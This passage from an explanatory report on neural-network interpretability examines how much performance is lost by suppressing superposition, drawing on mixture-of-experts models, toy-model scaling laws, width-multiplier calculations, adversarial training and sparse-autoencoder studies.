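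How an MoE model compares with dense models depends on whether they are matched by compute or by total parameters. For example, OLMoE, an openly available MoE model, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion on each token. After training on 100 billion tokens, it scored 50.2% without worked examples on the benchmarks that Park and colleagues used. It beat a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters (48.4%), which needs similar compute, but scored lower than a dense model with 3.8 billion (52.0%), which is still much smaller than OLMoE. The comparison is rough because the training data may have differed.

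Schug warns that an equal number of operations doesn't necessarily mean equal training time, because current hardware favours dense computation. With specially written routines for its experts, however, MoWE processed text only 2.3% more slowly than the dense model. That test measured the speed of running a trained model, not training one, and left out the final layer that scores possible next tokens.

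Training an MoE model can also take more work. The router has to learn which experts to use while the experts themselves are still learning, and an expert it rarely selects gets little training. Mankash and colleagues made 25 trial runs, some of them incomplete, to find settings that kept the router stable. In the pair of runs they plotted, MoWE had a higher loss than the dense model until about 5.5 billion tokens, more than halfway through training. In a pilot with shallower models and about 5 billion tokens, MoWE's final loss was 0.07 nats higher than the dense model's.

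### Where unrelated features can still share a unit

The neurons inside ordinary experts do seem to be less polysemantic than those in dense models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts from one or more neurons. In MoE models, probes on a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes on many, but in dense models single-neuron probes did much worse. As with the chess scores, finding one good neuron for a concept doesn't show that the other neurons are monosemantic.

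The experts may still combine unrelated features. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert specialises in several separate, narrow features rather than one broad subject. They used features from sparse autoencoders to explain the router's choices in gpt-oss-20b, an open MoE model from OpenAI. Their explanations detected these choices about 65% more accurately than earlier methods based on token statistics.

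This is compatible with the results for neurons, since an expert with thousands of neurons could use a separate neuron for each feature in its collection. But a single-neuron expert that specialised in a collection of features would be polysemantic, and Schug's tests don't show whether this happens.

Features can also mix when experts write to the residual stream. An ordinary MoE layer adds its experts' outputs together in the same coordinates. Mankash and colleagues found these coordinates no more readable than randomly rotated ones, and less readable than those of the dense model. MoWE keeps the outputs separate within a layer, but attention and later layers write to the same residual stream and can mix them. Even within a layer, many coordinates could still be polysemantic, because specificity was 0.523 and was measured only on strong activations.

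Combinations of experts are harder to check. *Interpretable by Construction* tests for experts that fire together more often than chance, but this test would be unreliable with a product-key router. Schug found that neurons that share a row or column tend to fire together, as expected from their shared scores, so they would fail the test even if each responded to a single feature.

*Interpretable by Construction*, which builds on PEER and MONET, reports that pools of its experts specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text. Its author says that the individual experts have not yet been shown to be monosemantic, and that every model so far has had fewer than a billion parameters and trained for a day or less.

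## Whether the cost shrinks or grows with model size

How the performance loss from suppressing superposition changes with model size plausibly depends on how many useful features the data contain. If the number is fixed, a large enough model can represent them all without superposition, and the loss eventually disappears. But if there are always rarer features worth representing, even a very large model has more features than dimensions, and the loss persists or grows.

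Experiments on language models provide little evidence about how the penalty changes with model size. SoLU's penalty was greater in larger models, but no published loss curves support that finding. The accuracy gap between MONET's experts and dense models had no clear trend across three sizes. Toy models provide better evidence because experimenters can vary the width and the amount of superposition separately.

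### How loss falls with width in a toy model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' main toy model, which compresses features into a narrower layer and recovers them through a ReLU. A feature that is present has a strength between 0 and 2, and inputs contain one feature on average. Some features are more common than others, and in the most important version, the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^(−*a*), so frequencies fall off faster when *a* is larger. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,240 features and trained networks with widths from 8 to 1,024.

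Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay. Enough weight decay shrinks the directions of rare features to almost nothing, and the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. To encourage superposition, they reversed the effect, pulling every feature direction towards a length of 1. They kept the data the same, so this was a direct test of suppressing superposition. At equal width, the networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

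A network of width *m* without superposition ideally recovers the *m* most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its loss is the combined frequency of the ignored features times 4/3, the average squared strength of a feature. If *a* is greater than 1 and the list of features is long, this loss falls as *m*^(−(*a*−1)). With *a* = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The trained networks closest to this ideal had roughly the predicted exponent.

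A network with strong superposition represents every feature, so its loss comes mainly from interference. The squares of a unit vector's *m* coordinates add to 1, so they average 1/*m*. If the feature directions are spread evenly, the squared overlap between two of them also averages 1/*m*. Squared error depends on squared overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/*m*, halving when the width doubles. The ReLU and the biases reduce the error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they don't change this relationship.

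The trained networks agreed with the prediction for three quite different sets of frequencies. With 10,240 features, the fitted exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law with *a* = 1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Without superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

Only about *m*²/2 directions can be spread this evenly in *m* dimensions. If there are more features, the rarest ones overlap heavily with each other. This overlap matters most when feature frequencies fall steeply. For *a* above 1.5, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent rose to about 2(*a* − 1). They have a rough argument for this rule but did not solve the model mathematically. The exponent was somewhat lower when the layer was wide enough for all the features to spread out.

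Widening a layer can also increase the number of features in superposition. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model, a layer below a critical width represents only some of the features, and its loss depends only weakly on width. Above the critical width, the layer represents every feature, and its loss falls in inverse proportion to width. A somewhat larger network may therefore use superposition for features that a smaller one ignored.

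### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction to be the corresponding row of the language-model head, the final weight matrix, which is used to score every possible next token.

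The heads had a nonzero row for every token, although the vocabularies are many times larger than the models' widths. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*, with considerable noise. To the models' losses on four collections of text, Liu and colleagues fitted the curve

*L* = *C*/*m*^β + *L*₀,

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. Each of the 16 combinations of model family and text had its own *L*₀, but all shared the same *C* and β. The fitted β was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. From published results for another series of models, Chinchilla, they inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

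The fit is consistent with superposition controlling the loss but doesn't establish it. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats tokens as the features and measures only the head, not the intermediate layers. A model's concepts, such as "this text is French", don't correspond to single tokens. The overlaps aren't strong evidence either, since even random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*.

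Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to width. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss from the transformer layers' processing falls at a similar rate to the loss from representation, so that the total still falls roughly as 1/*m*. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the two separately and reports that loss falls inversely with both width and depth. It describes the Pythia results as less conclusive about width and depth than about training time, because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes, but reports further support from other model families.

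Liu and colleagues cite another explanation for an exponent near 1, a theory in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, which average out as the network gets wider. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

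Every language model in the fit uses superposition in its head, which is the main limitation for estimating the cost of suppressing superposition. The fit gives the curve for models with superposition, but calculating the cost also requires an equivalent curve for language models without it, and none exists.

A rough calculation suggests that removing superposition from the head itself would hurt performance a lot. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If the exponent is exactly 1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 most common tokens make up about 66% of text. A head of width 1,000 that could represent only those tokens would miss the other 34%. It would still miss 14% at width 10,000.

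### How much wider the network would have to be

The toy model's two scaling rules imply a price in width, although Liu and colleagues don't calculate it. Suppose that a network of width *m* with superposition has a loss of 1/*m*, and a network of width *M* without it has a loss of *M*^(−(*a*−1)), leaving out constant factors. The losses are equal when

*M* = *m*^(1/(*a*−1)).

With *a* = 1.5, a network without superposition needs a width of *M* = *m*² to match a superposed network of width *m*. Matching a width of 100 takes a width of 10,000, and matching a width of 1,000 takes a width of 1,000,000, so the multiplier grows from 100 to 1,000.

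The formula holds for *a* between 1 and 1.5. When *a* is 1 or less, the combined frequency of the ignored features doesn't fall as a power of the width. When *a* is above 1.5, the loss with superposition falls as *m*^(−2(*a*−1)), and the required width is always *m*², which matches the formula's value at *a* = 1.5.

| *a* | Exponent without superposition | Exponent with superposition | Width to match 100 | Width to match 1,000 |
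|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 1 million |

The square makes sense geometrically because a layer with *m* dimensions can keep about *m*²/2 features nearly separate with superposition, but needs a dimension for each feature without it. When feature frequencies fall more slowly, the rarer features matter more, which increases the performance loss from suppressing superposition.

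These figures are rough, because the constants could change them considerably. With *a* = 1.5, for example, doubling the superposed network's loss would reduce the required width to a quarter, though the multiplier would still grow in proportion to *m*. The figures also extrapolate well beyond the experiments, in which no layer was wider than 1,024.

The loss gap at equal width, by contrast, shrinks as models get wider. With *a* = 1.5 and the constants set to 1, it is 0.100 − 0.010 = 0.090 at width 100, but only 0.032 − 0.001 = 0.031 at width 1,000. Suppressing superposition therefore adds less loss in wider models, but the multiple of width needed to make up for it grows. Both happen because each additional feature is rarer than the last, which shrinks the gap but means that closing even a small one takes an enormous number of features.

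All of this assumes that the list of features never ends. If it contains *n* features, a layer of width *n* can represent every one without overlap, so *M* never has to exceed *n*. With *a* = 1.5, the ignored features also have a smaller combined frequency, and the losses are equal when

1/√*M* − 1/√*n* = 1/*m*.

The table compares an endless list with one of 100,000 features.

| Width with superposition | Width without, endless list | Multiplier | Width without, 100,000 features | Multiplier |
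|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,800 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 58,000 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 94,000 | 9.4 |

With a finite list, the multiplier rises at first, peaks at about 79 when the width is √*n*, or 316, and then falls, so both expectations can be correct at different sizes. If a language model had 100 million features with these frequencies, the peak would come at a width of 10,000. Adler and Shavit's estimate of hundreds of millions of features or more would put the peak at an even larger width. But nobody knows the true number of features or how quickly their frequencies fall, so we can't tell from this which side of the peak current models are on.

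The calculation concerns the width needed to keep feature directions at right angles, whether or not they line up with neurons. The toy model's compressed layer is linear, like a word embedding, so its coordinates are arbitrary. The same is true of the input to the language-model head.

A network could therefore have monosemantic neurons without this penalty. In one of Jermyn and colleagues' tasks, almost all the hidden neurons were monosemantic although the layer's input and output both used superposition. A transformer might similarly keep superposition in its residual stream while its MLP neurons are monosemantic. SoLU acts only on the MLP layers, so the residual stream can still use superposition. This is one reason why SoLU's penalty of 30–50% of model size can't be compared with a width multiplier of 100 or 1,000. Removing superposition from the residual stream too would probably carry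 a far larger penalty.

Contrary to most interpretability research, Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They cite nGPT as a possible example. This architecture keeps hidden states and rows of weights at a fixed length and trains faster than ordinary transformers, but they did not test whether superposition causes its advantage. They also note that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in other abilities, such as reasoning, which would be a cost or benefit that the loss doesn't measure.

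### Task difficulty relative to capacity

A larger network has more spare capacity only if its task doesn't grow with it. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested how the balance between network size and task size affects superposition in small networks.

Their measure starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's activations. If *p*ᵢ is dictionary entry *i*'s share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

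*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A ratio above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and its autoencoder has eight active entries. If all eight have equal shares, *F* is 8 and the ratio is 2. If one entry has half of the total activation and the other seven share the rest equally, *F* is 5.3 and the ratio is 1.3.

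In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In a real network, its value depends on the autoencoder's size and training. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings and caution against treating it as a literal count of features.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to study adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition makes toy networks more vulnerable to such inputs, so adversarial training should push a network to reduce superposition. Bereska's team tested this on image classifiers, varying the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the width of the network.

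The effect of adversarial training depended on how demanding the task was relative to the network's capacity. In two-class problems, training increased the number of effective features, up to double. In ten-class problems, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes scarcity and abundance.

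The results also depended on layer depth. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers had up to four times as many as before. When the network was a quarter as wide, the late layers no longer gained features.

These results count against the idea that a larger network will separate its features when superposition becomes a disadvantage. With the number of neurons fixed, more effective features means more superposition, so the pressure to reduce superposition instead increased it in the networks with the most spare capacity. A possible reason is that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some features.

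But adversarial training rewards robustness and affects superposition only indirectly, so a penalty on overlapping directions might produce a different pattern. The experiments also compare feature counts and don't measure how much suppressing superposition raises the loss, or how much larger a model must be to compensate. A few results don't fit the two regimes. For example, some two-class networks have fewer effective features than three-class ones.

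Dropout gave a result closer to the first expectation. On a small artificial task, it reduced the number of effective features by up to half and lowered accuracy. Wider networks lost a smaller share of their features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages redundant storage, which uses up capacity that a wide network can more easily spare.

They also tested transformers on two tasks with a limited number of features, reversing and sorting short sequences. The models settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed a 45-dimensional reversal model below about one dimension per effective feature, it lost features instead of putting them in superposition, and eventually failed at the task. They think it didn't use superposition because the features aren't sparse. Banning superposition wouldn't hurt a wide model on such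 a task, but ordinary text has far more features, and most of them are rare.

### Training speed

Suppressing superposition might also make training slower. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly networks learn with and without superposition. In their toy task, a network has to reproduce 1,024 sparse features, each multiplied by a fixed importance. The frequency of feature *i* is proportional to *i*^(−*a*) and its importance is *i*^(−*b*).

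The network without superposition has 1,024 dimensions, one for each feature. The network with superposition uses a fixed random embedding to compress the features into fewer dimensions, typically 128 to 512. A learned matrix then acts on the compressed features, and a ReLU with learned biases decodes the result.

Without superposition, the network learns common features first and takes a long time to learn the rare ones. Chen and colleagues derive that its loss falls with training time *t* as *t*^(−(*a*+2*b*−1)/*a*). With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, the exponent is 0.09. With superposition, the measured exponent was about 1 for every combination of *a* and *b* they tested. The random embedding mixes common and rare features, so the network learns all of them at a similar rate. At one point in training, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features, while the network with superposition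 had partly learned all 1,024.

The tenfold acceleration that Chen and colleagues describe is a ratio of exponents, not of training times. If the loss followed these power laws throughout training, halving it would multiply the number of steps by 2 with superposition and by 2,048 without it.

The compressed network's advantage is temporary, however. Its loss eventually levels off above zero because it has too few dimensions, while the loss of a network with a dimension for each feature can keep falling towards zero. A developer who stops training early might therefore prefer superposition even in a network wide enough to avoid it. Suppression could therefore hurt performance in larger models too, if rare features still account for much of their loss when training ends.

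The advantage also depends on the data. When feature frequencies fall exponentially, the exponent without superposition is also about 1. When they fall linearly to zero, the exponent is about 2, so the network without superposition learns faster.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in language models. The toy networks were trained with plain gradient descent, which makes small updates for rare features. Most language models use optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, which might already reduce this problem. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports that language models' loss falls as training time to the power of about −1/3 and attributes this to the softmax in the output, an explanation that doesn't involve superposition. Shi and colleagues say nobody has established a comparable acceleration in trained language models.

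### Replacing activations and removing weights

Two other kinds of experiment seem to show how the performance lost to interpretability changes with model size. In the first, researchers replace a large model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the resulting loss. They can then convert that loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained such an autoencoder on GPT-4 with a 16-million-entry dictionary. Only 7% of the entries never became active, so even a dictionary this large was far from exhausting the available directions, though some of those directions may split a single feature.

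A loss measured this way comes from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. GPT-4 learned with superposition, and its later layers were not trained on the autoencoder's output, so the loss could be large even if a model trained without superposition would perform well. The loss could also be small even if such a model would perform badly, because the autoencoder has millions of units and compresses their output back into GPT-4's original, superposed space.

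The second comparison comes from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but performance worse. This trade-off improved with model size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a larger sparse model can match a smaller one's performance with smaller circuits, or outperform it with similarly interpretable circuits.

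Gao and colleagues' results suggest that models with a larger total size lose less performance for a given degree of interpretability. But the researchers restricted connections between neurons and did not prohibit overlapping features, and circuit size doesn't measure superposition. Part of the performance loss comes from the difficulty of training with very few nonzero weights, and total size is an unusual measure for models in which most weights are zero.

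Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to testing whether extra neurons prevent the loss in performance. The experimenters split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and raised accuracy rather than lowering it, especially when many features had been sharing each neuron. Widening also improved several image classifiers. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well as a deliberate split, so much of the benefit may come from having more neurons with fewer connections each. However, the networks were small, and the method required more neurons.
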